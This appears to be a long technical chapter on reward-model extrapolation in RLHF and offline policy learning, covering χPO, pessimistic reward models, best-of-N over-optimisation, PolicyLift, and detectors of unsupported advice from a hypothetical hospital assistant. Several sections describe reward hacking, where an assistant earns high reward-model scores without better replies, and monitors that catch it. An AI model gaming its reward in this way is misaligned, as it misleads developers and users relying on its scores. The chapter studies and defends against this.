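A reward model returns a score for any text, much as the additive model returned a recovery rate for kidney patients on drug B. During training, the assistant's replies drift away from those that people compared, so the scores increasingly depend on extrapolation. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a counterfactual problem, distinct from ordinary overfitting, because the comparisons don't show how people would have judged replies they never compared.

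As with the rare treatments, a search for the highest score tends to pick overrated options. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this for best-of-$N$ selection, in which a reward model chooses among $N$ drafts. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 drafts. On BBH-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Generating more drafts increases the chance of getting a correct answer, but also of getting an unusual one that the reward model overrates.

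Training the assistant directly on the scores can do more damage. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small model to summarise online posts. Before this training, another language model acting as judge preferred its summaries to human ones 25.6% of the time. The figure was 7.2% after training with nothing to hold the model near its starting point, and 40.2% after training with the usual penalty for moving away from it.

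### Why the KL penalty is a weak guard

That penalty is the KL divergence from the reference policy, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. The assistant maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\,\hat r(x,a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

If the reference policy writes a reply one time in a million, a policy that always gives that reply has a KL divergence of $\log(10^6)$, or about 14 nats, from the reference. With $\beta=0.05$, a common setting, the penalty is only 0.7 reward points. If the reward model mistakenly scores the reply one point above all the others, the formula multiplies its odds by $e^{20}$, and the assistant gives it 99.8% of the time.

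The logarithm makes the penalty grow far more slowly than the uncertainty. A better measure of the uncertainty is the coverage coefficient, the average ratio between the two policies' probabilities:

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right).$$

For the one-in-a-million reply, $C$ is a million. The chi-squared divergence differs from $C$ only by a constant shift and scale, so a chi-squared penalty is also on the order of a million.

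A short derivation shows why this ratio is the right one to penalise. Write $e(x,a)$ for the reward model's error. Reweighting the replies and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right)\le\sqrt{C(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(e^2)}.$$

Suppose the reward model is wrong by one point on the rare reply and right on every other reply. Its mean squared error on the reference policy's replies is one in a million, so it would pass almost any test on held-out comparisons. For a policy that always gives the rare reply, the bound is $\sqrt{10^6\times10^{-6}}=1$, which is exactly the error. The coefficient also determines the effective sample size for evaluating $\pi$, which is about $n/C(\pi)$ with $n$ logged replies. A million logged replies would therefore give about as much information about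 this policy as one reply sampled from the policy itself.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues build the stronger penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO solves the formula above for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes a loss for the policy itself:

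$$-\sum\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(\rho_+)-\beta\,\phi(\rho_-)\big),\qquad \rho_\pm=\frac{\pi(a_\pm\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_\pm\mid x)},$$

where $a_+$ is the reply that the rater preferred and $a_-$ is the other. DPO uses $\phi(z)=\log z$. The new method, χPO, uses $\phi(z)=z+\log z$ and clips very large differences. The added $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm stays because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a reply's probability to exactly zero, and the substitution then fails.

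With this change, a reply's probability can rise only roughly in proportion to its reward divided by $\beta$, rather than exponentially. At $\beta=0.05$, the overrated reply that came to dominate the assistant's replies under the KL penalty would appear about once in 55,000 replies.

An example from the paper has four possible replies. The numbers below are for 1,000 comparisons and $\beta=0.05$:

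| Reply | Reference policy | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 99% |
| Rare, good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Rare, bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.5% |
| Common, bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | 0.03% |

The reward model must identify which of the two rare replies is good. In about 14% of such datasets neither reply appears, so the comparisons are equally consistent with either one being good. When the model selects the wrong one, as it did here, DPO's average true reward is 0.02, far below the reference policy's 0.25, while χPO's is close to 0.5. DPO also lowered the probability of both replies that people had judged, including the one they preferred. Several teams have noticed this pattern in practice.

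Raising $\beta$ to 0.15 would fix most of the problem in this example, because DPO would then give the safe reply 94% of the time. But Huang and colleagues show that even with the best $\beta$ at each sample size, DPO approaches the safe reply's value far more slowly than χPO as data accumulate.

For any policy $\pi^*$ that the developer would like to match, a suitable $\beta$ limits χPO's shortfall, with probability at least $1-\delta$, to a constant times

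$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the reward differences that the candidates imply. This bound needs only single-policy coverage, while DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered candidate.

The guarantee assumes that the candidates include the best policy under the new penalty, and its constants are large. With rewards up to 5, $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is about 22,000. The right $\beta$ also depends on $C(\pi^*)$, which the developer doesn't know. A fixed $\beta$ still gives a bound, but one that grows with $C(\pi^*)$ instead of its square root. People's preferences also may not follow a single score. If they prefer one reply to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, no reward function can fit those preferences.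 Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer a guarantee based on single-policy coverage for such general preferences.

They compared the methods on summaries by a model with a billion parameters, using another language model as judge:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
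| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard setup, and the difference there isn't significant. Xu and colleagues later reimplemented χPO and found much the same on summaries, where it scored 39.2% and DPO scored 38.8%. When continuing film reviews in a positive tone, χPO scored 92.8 and DPO 95.0. The stronger penalty seems to help mainly when the developer trains too long or sets $\beta$ too low. It is still useful because a developer with only a log can't easily tell when either has happened.

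### Pessimism in the reward model

Xu and colleagues lower the scores of suspicious replies before the assistant trains on them. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

1. For each prompt, draw 64 replies from a base model and take the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower that reply's score relative to a typical reply, while still predicting the human comparisons well.

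If the comparisons support a high score, lowering it makes the predictions worse, so the score mostly stays. If the score came from extrapolation, the reward model can lower it at little cost. The summarising model's win rates against human summaries were:

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

With the pessimistic reward model, the KL penalty was unnecessary and made the summaries worse. But the best result with each reward model was about the same, so on this task PET mostly replaced the penalty with another safeguard. The gain was clearer on the film reviews, where PET scored 98.3 and the ordinary method with a KL penalty scored 91.8. That test is also more reliable because the model that scored the results also produced the training preferences, so the true reward was known.

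The unpenalised policy trained with PET had a KL divergence of 114 nats from the reference policy, compared with 9 for the ordinary method with its penalty. The reference policy would almost never write such summaries, judging by their likelihood, yet they were about as good. Likelihood may exaggerate the gap, since a summary can have unusual wording but ordinary content.

### Pessimism when choosing a draft

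Yu and colleagues leave the reward model alone and penalise unusual drafts at the moment of selection. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a text, using ordinary replies from the assistant. The prediction should be accurate for text like those replies and poor for anything else. The selected draft is the one with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x,a)-\lambda\,\|\text{predicted}-\text{actual representation}\|^2.$$

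They argue that limits on the whole distribution of selected replies are too blunt, because these limits treat all unusual replies alike, including good ones. The table shows accuracy with 512 drafts from a three-billion-parameter model. MATH-500 is a set of harder maths problems.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
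| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty carried over surprisingly well to other tasks, given that the small network learned only from replies to GSM8K problems. But on MATH-500 and BBH-Hard, picking the most typical draft and ignoring the reward model worked best. Much of the benefit there came from reducing the influence of a poor reward model. On GSM8K, combining the reward model with the penalty did slightly better than the penalty alone, which suggests the reward model still helped when its scores were more reliable.

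The penalty also measures whether a reply is unusual, and a typical reply can still be wrong. If the assistant often makes the same mistake, the small network will have seen many examples of it and will predict its representation accurately.

### Fresh labels on the current model's replies

Because the behaviour policy is a model, developers can also collect the missing data directly. They have the current assistant write new replies, ask people to compare them, and train it again. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why this helps more than the same number of extra labels on old replies. Each round moves the assistant closer to the best policy, so its next replies cover that policy better and the labels on them are more informative.

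They compare the number of labels needed to get within an error $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. With replies from the original model only, the number grows as $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ measures how badly that model covers the best policy. With fresh replies, it grows as about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ plus a term in $1/\varepsilon^2$ that doesn't involve $C$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the factor multiplying $C$ falls from 10,000 to about 5. The first batch still needs roughly $C$ labels, so fresh labelling won't help much if the original model practically never writes a good reply. The theory also assumes a simple class of policies and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

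The KL penalty is more useful in this setting. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that under such a penalty, a policy with a higher value is also guaranteed to cover the best policy better. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\beta=1$, a policy within 0.1 of the best penalised value has a coverage coefficient of at most about 1.9. At $\beta=0.05$, however, the constant in the bound exceeds $10^{17}$, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful at common settings.

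Kim and colleagues tested fresh labels on an eight-billion-parameter chat model. Its length-adjusted win rate against a stronger model started at 32.0%. Three passes over a fixed dataset raised it to 41.3%, while three rounds with fresh replies raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. In a separate summarisation test, training on the first round's replies stopped helping after one pass and then did harm, while training on fresh replies kept improving results over five rounds.

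In the summarisation test, the fresh-reply runs used five times as many labelled pairs, so part of their advantage may come from having more data. The labels in both tests came from a reward model rather than people, so the experiments show that fresh replies help an assistant match its labeller. If the labeller is itself extrapolating on the new replies, more rounds will teach the assistant the labeller's mistakes.

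Adding rounds can also weaken the safeguard. In each round, a method called REBEL penalises distance from the previous round's model instead of the original one. After five rounds with the same $\beta$, the total pull towards high scores is five times as strong as the developer chose. In the chat test, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

### PolicyLift: choosing a type of reply

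None of these methods uses a log that contains replies and outcomes but no comparisons. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case with PolicyLift, a three-stage method that learns what type of reply to give and leaves the writing to the system that produced the log.

**Learning codes.** A neural network assigns each logged reply $A$ to one of a few codes $C$, eight in the experiments. Training minimises

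$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(Y_i-f(X_i,C_i)\big)^2+\beta\sum_c D\big(P_X,P_{X\mid c}\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p_C\,\|\,\text{uniform}).$$

The first term favours codes that help predict the outcome $Y$ from the context $X$. The second measures how much the contexts in which the old system used each code differ from contexts in general, so it favours codes with good overlap. The third discourages very rare codes and prevents the network from assigning every reply the same code.

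PolicyLift fits a model that predicts the average outcome for each context and code. In each context, it picks the code with the highest predicted average outcome among those with an estimated propensity of at least 3%.

To write a reply, the old system writes drafts until one has the chosen code, and PolicyLift sends that draft. After a set number of failed drafts, PolicyLift sends an ordinary draft instead.

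Suppose the clinic's replies came from software, and the log shows these results for patients who missed a dose:

| Type of reply | Share of replies | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Call the clinic | 60% | 50% |
| Specific instructions | 30% | 70% |
| Reassurance | 10% | 40% |

The old system solves 55% of problems. A policy that always gives specific instructions would solve 70%, and it would need an average of about three drafts per reply (1 / 0.3).

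The 70% is reliable only because the old system writes the instructions. Suppose 25 of the 30 points are short instructions, which solve 76% of problems, and the other 5 are long, which solve 40%. Taking the first matching draft keeps this mix, so patients get the same average as recorded in the log. If a different model wrote only long instructions, they would solve only 40% of problems, which is worse than before. Schweisthal and colleagues prove in general that, without confounding, a policy's true value over codes equals its value when the old system writes the replies, provided that drafting continues until a match.

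PolicyLift draws many drafts, as best-of-$N$ selection and R-LLMC do, but it takes the first match instead of searching for the highest score, so extra drafts don't make it more likely to pick an overrated reply. The propensity model may also mistakenly give 6% probability to a type of reply that the old system never writes in that context. This kind of mistake undermines many support constraints, but with PolicyLift no draft will match, and the patient gets an ordinary reply.

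### How well PolicyLift worked

Schweisthal and colleagues first used simulated data in which replies with the same code could have very different outcomes. When the codes were correct and the best one was chosen, PolicyLift's method of writing replies improved on the old system by 0.62. A separately trained generator for the same codes lowered the value by 2.17.

They then tested the full method on three datasets. The gains over the old system, with standard errors over five runs, were:

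| Codes | Simulated data | Headlines | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyLift | 0.158 ± 0.008 | 0.048 ± 0.010 | 0.133 ± 0.003 |
| Trained only to predict outcomes | 0.155 ± 0.008 | 0.006 ± 0.003 | 0.150 ± 0.028 |
| Clusters of similar replies | 0.002 ± 0.004 | 0.022 ± 0.000 | 0.090 ± 0.004 |
| Random | 0.005 ± 0.004 | 0.040 ± 0.008 | 0.012 ± 0.002 |

The film test is the most realistic. A language model wrote short descriptions for users of a film-rating site, and a simulator trained on real ratings scored them. PolicyLift raised the average score from 0.103 to 0.236, matching a method that also had data on which of 100 prompts had produced each description.

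PolicyLift's codes gave a gain on every dataset, but on each one a simpler scheme did about as well. The result on headlines is hard to interpret because random codes, which carry no information about a headline, produced most of the gain, so some of it probably came from another part of the test. The simulated reward also depended only on the type of headline, and the learners received features derived from the simulator's hidden types. Both favour a method that groups replies. No person responded to the new text in any of the tests.

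### What grouping loses

PolicyLift can't choose between replies with the same code. In the clinic example, sending only short instructions would solve 76% of problems instead of 70%, but the developer would need codes that separate short instructions from long ones. More codes would allow such choices, but each code would have fewer logged cases.

The possible gain also depends on how varied the old system's replies were. In the simulation, Schweisthal and colleagues made the old system use one type of reply about 91% of the time in each context. The possible gain with the correct codes fell from 0.62 to 0.04, because most alternatives no longer met the 3% minimum. Even codes that just meet the minimum are hard to use. The film test allowed 20 drafts, and for a code with a propensity of 3%, the chance that none of them matches is $0.97^{20}$, or 54%, in which case the user would get an ordinary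 reply.

The largest obstacle to using PolicyLift on logs of human decisions is that it has to keep sampling the system that wrote the log. A clinic can't ask its nurses to keep drafting replies until one has the right code. The clinic could train a model to imitate them, but the recorded 70% would no longer apply if that model wrote a different mix of instructions.

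## Detecting extrapolation in a deployed assistant

Suppose the hospital's deployed assistant recommends drug B for a patient with kidney failure. Nobody will know for 30 days whether the patient recovers. Until then, a detector for unsupported advice can use only the patient's record, the recommended drug and the old log.

### Unfamiliar patients and unsupported treatments

Patients with kidney failure make up a third of this hospital's log, so a test for unusual patients wouldn't flag them, even though none of them got B. Conversely, a propensity cutoff could allow either recommendation for the six-year-old at the hospital that treats only adults, although the log contains no children.

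Oberst and colleagues use measurements of iris flowers to demonstrate the problem of unfamiliar cases. They let two species stand for two treatments and looked for the region where the species have similar dimensions. An earlier method called MaxBox, which doesn't check where the data lie, produced a rule that also covered several flowers of a third species, although the data contained no flowers of that species.

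A single score for how often a type of patient and a treatment appear together would not distinguish rare patients from rarely given treatments. Suppose pregnant patients make up 1% of a log and 90% of them got treatment B, while patients with liver disease make up a third of the log and 2.7% of them got B. Each combination accounts for 0.9% of the log, but B is standard for the pregnant patients and rare for those with liver disease.

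The distinction also affects what the assistant should do next. It can recommend drug A for the kidney patient, since 100 similar patients received that drug. The log supports neither drug for the child, so the doctor has to decide without the assistant's recommendation.

### Propensities and counts of similar cases

The simplest signal is the estimated propensity of the recommended action, $\hat b(\pi(x)\mid x)$. The system flags the recommendation if this propensity falls below a cutoff such as 5%. This check can miss an untried action if the propensity model overestimates its probability, as when a logistic regression gave 6% to an option that nobody in the group had taken. The estimate also doesn't show whether it is based on 50 similar patients or 5,000.

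A more direct check is to find the $k$ most similar logged patients and count how many got the recommended drug. If none did, the true propensity among such patients is below $1-0.05^{1/k}$ with 95% confidence. This upper bound is 14% for 20 patients and 3% for 100.

The count depends on what "similar" means. Suppose each record has 48 unrelated measurements, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two patients then averages 96 and typically varies by about 20. If kidney failure shifts one measurement by three standard deviations, it adds only 9 to the squared distance. The patients nearest to someone with kidney failure would include many without it, some of them on B. Developers can avoid this by requiring an exact match on the conditions that doctors consider decisive.

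Oberst and colleagues compared several such detectors on data from a US job-training study. The data combined participants in a randomised trial with people outside it. Only trial participants could have been assigned to the training, so trial membership shows who had both options. In the table, a "catch" is a person without both options whom the detector marks as outside the overlap region.

| Detector | Share caught | False alarms among people with both options |
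|---|---|---|
| Range check on each variable | 88% | 38% |
| Learned boundary around each group (one-class SVM) | 78% | 14% |
| Propensities from nearest neighbours | 86% | 5% |
| Propensities from logistic regression | 90% | 9% |

OverRule's short, readable rules achieved rates of 84% and 6%, almost the same as the nearest-neighbour detector's. The test was fairly easy because the trial's eligibility criteria made its participants very different from the people outside it. If a hospital's doctors avoid one drug for one kind of patient, the gap in its logs may be much less obvious.

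### Disagreement among models

Disagreement among several critics or reward models, which pessimistic learners use as a penalty, can also serve as an alarm. For $K$ critics, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the ordinary sample variance:

$$\sigma^2(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(Q_k(s,a)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar Q$ is the critics' average. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a common design for reward models, in which each reply gets a score $r$, an uncertainty $u$ and the bounds $r\pm\beta u$. A developer could flag any recommendation whose lower bound falls below the estimate for the usual treatment.

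Such a warning would be useful because scores become less accurate on unfamiliar material. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studied a model that scores each step in solutions to problems with images. On problems like those in its training data, its errors centred on zero. They were substantially larger on a geometry set it hadn't seen, and on another unfamiliar set it overrated steps more strongly.

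With only a few models, however, the measured disagreement is noisy. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give its relative error as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ for $K$ models. The error is 100% for three models and about 71% for five, and reducing it to 20% would take 51.

A variance also hides the pattern of the scores. Suppose eight reward models give a reply 2 points and two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.6. Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious score that uses all the values:

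$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)\approx \bar r-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

A large $\beta$ gives the mean score and a very small one gives the lowest. At $\beta=0.05$, the exact formula gives −0.92, close to the scores from the two models that disagree with the rest. The approximation gives −14.6, far below any score in the ensemble. For an alarm, showing the doctor or developer that two of the ten models gave low scores seems better than reducing the scores to a variance.

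The more serious problem is that models can agree on a wrong answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* assumes that the uncertainty limits how wrong a reward can be. That assumption fails if every model extrapolates in the same way, as an ensemble of additive models would for kidney patients on B. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models with different pretraining seeds are more robust than models that differ only in fine-tuning, but even they share some failures. Pei and colleagues' R-LLMC system filters treatments by the disagreement between two value estimates, but they caution that this gap isn't a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

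### Calibrated intervals for rewards

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, get an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model. The method works as follows:

1. Train the model to predict quantiles of a reply's rating, such as the score that 10% of ratings fall below, then 20%, and so on. These divide the scale into bands.
2. On held-out replies with known ratings, find how many adjacent bands it takes to cover each rating, using the narrowest run of bands available.
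3. Choose the number of bands that covers 90% of those ratings.
4. For a new reply, report the width of the narrowest run of that many bands.

To test the method, Pan and colleagues measured each method's prediction error on the half of the test replies for which its estimated uncertainty was lowest. The table shows the mean squared errors on three datasets of rated replies. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and compares the resulting predictions.

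| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Calibrated intervals | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The intervals did best on all three. But the methods also make different predictions, so part of the intervals' lead may come from a more accurate model rather than a better way to tell which predictions to trust.

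It's also unclear how well the result holds for unsupported replies. The test replies came from the same datasets as the training replies, and Pan and colleagues warn that the calibration may fail when an assistant's replies shift during training. Even without a shift, the finite-sample 90% guarantee holds only on average. If 2% of replies are unusual, the intervals could miss all of their ratings and still reach 90% by covering just under 92% of the rest. A wide interval can also mean that raters disagree about a familiar kind of reply.

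Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary preference training records a 51% preference and a 99% preference with the same label, which makes the resulting uncertainty estimates less reliable. They suggest keeping the annotators' confidence and training on it.

### InfoRM's outlier distance

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which an assistant earns high scores without giving better replies. It measures how far the reward model's internal representation of a reply lies from those of ordinary replies.

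Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each reply into a vector $s$ of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training maximises

$$I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the pair of replies, $S$ their vectors and $Y$ the human preference between them. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours vectors that predict the preference, and the second penalises other information about the replies. The detector then has four steps:

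1. Collect replies from the assistant as it was before reinforcement learning, and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their vectors.
2. Compute each new reply's squared Mahalanobis distance, $D^2=(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$. This measures departures relative to the usual spread in each direction, so it can detect an unusual combination of values that are ordinary on their own.
3. If the vectors are roughly normal, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per number in the vector. Flag the reply if a distance at least this large has a probability below 0.01.
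4. Report the share of replies flagged, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP.

In practice, Miao and colleagues also filter the reference replies to make them closer to normal, and apply a further mapping that makes outliers easier to see.

The tests covered four language models with seven or eight billion parameters and 15 datasets, and GPT-4 labeled which replies were hacked. The hacked replies consistently lay much further from the reference replies than the normal ones did. In a comparison on one model and dataset, Euclidean and cosine distance didn't clearly separate the two groups. Detection also depended on InfoRM's compression. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation didn't reliably correspond to hacking, so developers can't simply add this detector to any reward model.

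The MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as outliers appeared. Stopping training at that point substantially improved an assistant trained with an ordinary reward model, which then did better than one trained with a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues also used the MOP to choose settings such as the compression coefficient $\beta$. When $\beta$ was below 0.1, the share of outliers rose late in training.

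They also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. On prompts that test for harmful replies, Llama3-8B trained with InfoRM alone won 25% of comparisons against the same model trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, and lost 27%. Adding the distance penalty raised wins to 42% and reduced losses to 19%, again with GPT-4 as judge.

These are good results for training, but weaker evidence for an alarm on individual recommendations. The distance plots show a clear separation but don't give a catch rate at the 0.01 cutoff. GPT-4 also checked for only three kinds of fault: heavy repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question, so a fluent, relevant reply that recommends the wrong dose would not count as hacked.

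The reference replies are also a problem because, in these experiments, the assistant learned to write from one collection of conversations, while the reward model learned from comparisons in two other datasets. A reply can therefore be close to the assistant's early replies even if people never judged anything like it.

A distance can also stay small for a combination that the log lacks. In the hospital log, describe each case by three yes-or-no variables: severe infection, kidney failure and drug B. The squared distance is 8.0 for a mild patient on B, of whom there are 20, and 11.4 for a kidney patient on B, of whom there are none. The 1% cutoff for three variables is 11.3, so the test barely catches the gap. If the record had five more variables unrelated to these, the cutoff would rise to 20.1 but the average distance for a kidney patient on B only to 16.4. The test would usually miss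 a gap that a simple count finds at once. (Yes-or-no variables aren't normal, so the cutoffs are only approximate.)

### How many alarms are correct

A detector with impressive error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if unsupported advice is rare. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 2% are unsupported, and a detector catches 90% of those with false alarms on 5% of the rest:

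| | Recommendations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 200 | 180 |
| Supported | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27%, are correct, and 20 unsupported recommendations go unflagged. With the error rates from the job-training study, 26% of the nearest-neighbour detector's flags would be correct. The range check would raise 3,900 flags, of which fewer than 5% would be correct.

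Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a random unfamiliar case a higher score than a random familiar one. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar cases are. If the scores in the example are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the detector has an AUROC of 0.98, yet nearly three quarters of its flags are false.

A high AUROC for unfamiliar inputs also doesn't guarantee that a detector will find the most serious mistakes. In image tests by *probly* (2026), ensembles clearly beat a single model at recognising unfamiliar images. But *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared 15 methods on eight image datasets and found that the method with the highest average AUROC came 14th at ranking predictions by regret, meaning how much worse they were than the best possible prediction. When the networks had trained on a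 single label per image, the method with the highest AUROC came ninth.

Developers can get more useful flags by concentrating on groups where unsupported recommendations are common. If 20% of a group's recommendations are unsupported, 82% of the same detector's flags there are correct. In the original example, a follow-up check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags from 27% to 87%, but it would miss 18 more unsupported recommendations. This works only if the two checks' errors are unrelated, which wouldn't be true of two cutoffs based on the same propensity model.

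### Monitoring many recommendations

A hospital can also watch for changes across all the assistant's recommendations, for example by tracking the share whose estimated propensity falls below the cutoff. If that share is usually 2% and the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations a week, the weekly count will typically vary between about 11 and 29 by chance alone. A count of 40 deserves investigation, since the patients, the records or the assistant may have changed.

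A low overall share of unsupported recommendations can hide a high share in one group. If 200 of 10,000 recommendations are unsupported, and all 200 are among the 250 made for kidney patients, then 80% of the advice for that group has no support. Developers should therefore calculate the share separately for each important group.

The effective sample size can also look adequate overall when it is zero for one group. In the hospital log, the policy "give everyone B" has an effective sample size of 64 out of 300, which passes the 10% rule of thumb. But within the groups, it is 20 for mild infections, 80 for severe ones and zero for kidney failure.

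It also needs updating as the mix of patients changes. Suppose 80% of patients after launch have mild infections and the rest have severe ones. A developer can allow for this by multiplying each logged patient's weight by their severity group's new share of patients divided by its old share. The effective sample size of the same policy on the same log then falls from 64 to 31.

### Why overrides are hard to interpret

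Hospitals can also count how often doctors override the assistant. Recording overrides takes no extra work, and a doctor may notice a problem that isn't in the data. But a doctor who rejects B for a kidney patient may know that it is dangerous, have noticed something about this patient, or never have prescribed it. Whenever the doctor and the assistant disagree, the log records only how the doctor's choice turned out.

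The base rate of unsupported recommendations matters here too. If 200 of 10,000 recommendations are unsupported, and doctors override 60% of those and 10% of the others, only about 11% of the 1,100 overrides will concern unsupported recommendations.

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the assistant may have improved or busy doctors may have stopped checking it. If doctors see the detector's flag before they decide, their overrides are not an independent check on the detector.

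For a random sample of patients, the hospital could ask doctors to enter their own choice before they see the assistant's advice, and to give a reason if they disagree with it. This takes some extra work, but it separates doctors who actually agree with the advice from those who defer to it.

### Testing a detector by hiding cases

Real gaps make poor tests because nobody knows what the missing outcomes would have been. A developer can instead create an artificial gap where the log has plenty of data:

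1. Choose a group and an action, such as severe infections and drug B, which has 80 cases in the hospital log.
2. Remove those cases from all the data that the learner, the propensity model and the detector train on.
3. Retrain everything and make recommendations for held-out patients with severe infections.
4. Measure how many recommendations of B the system flags in that group, and how many supported recommendations it flags elsewhere.

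If the retrained learner stops recommending B to these patients, the detector will have nothing to flag, so the developer can run it on the hidden combination directly. The hidden outcomes also show whether the learner's estimates were wrong. An additive model would learn from the mild patients that B adds ten points and correctly predict a 60% recovery rate for severe patients given B. The system should still flag B for severe patients, because the prediction is correct only by luck.

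Removing the cases can make the test too easy. In the hospital log, it would leave 20 patients with severe infections out of 220, instead of 100 out of 300. A detector of unusual patients might then raise an alarm just because severe infections had become rare. Giving the remaining 20 patients more weight restores the group's original share of the log and makes the test specific to the missing treatment.

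Published tests of exactly this kind are hard to find. In a related experiment, Oberst and colleagues removed a type of patient instead of an action. They started with 5,000 patients from a study of antibiotic prescriptions and deleted all men with an irregular heartbeat, about 5% of the patients. They then checked whether OverRule's rules excluded such men. At the settings they recommend, the search found the right exclusion in every run, but the final rules contained it in only 62% of runs. Many of the other rules excluded chance combinations, such as two rare drugs that no patient had taken together.

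Artificial gaps are probably easier to detect than real ones. Doctors had treated the hidden patients with B, so the log may contain other patients much like them on the same drug. In a real gap, where doctors avoid a drug altogether, those similar cases may be missing too. Hiding several groups of different sizes, and sometimes leaving 1% of the cases in place, would better test a detector on both missing and weak overlap.

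### When the assistant shapes its own log

Once doctors start following the assistant's recommendations, those decisions become part of the log. If they accept its advice for 30 of the next 100 kidney patients, the propensity for B in the new log will be 30%. A detector trained on this log will stop raising the alarm.

If the hospital retrains before the 30-day outcomes arrive, the alarm stops even though no new evidence has come in. A model that imitates doctors' choices would also learn to propose B, even though those choices came from the assistant.

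The outcomes can mislead even when they are available. If doctors accept B mainly for the stronger kidney patients and the log doesn't record who is strong, B can look better than A while being worse for everyone, as in the earlier example of fit and frail patients. The detector correctly finds that the gap in overlap has closed, but it can't detect the confounding that now biases the comparison.

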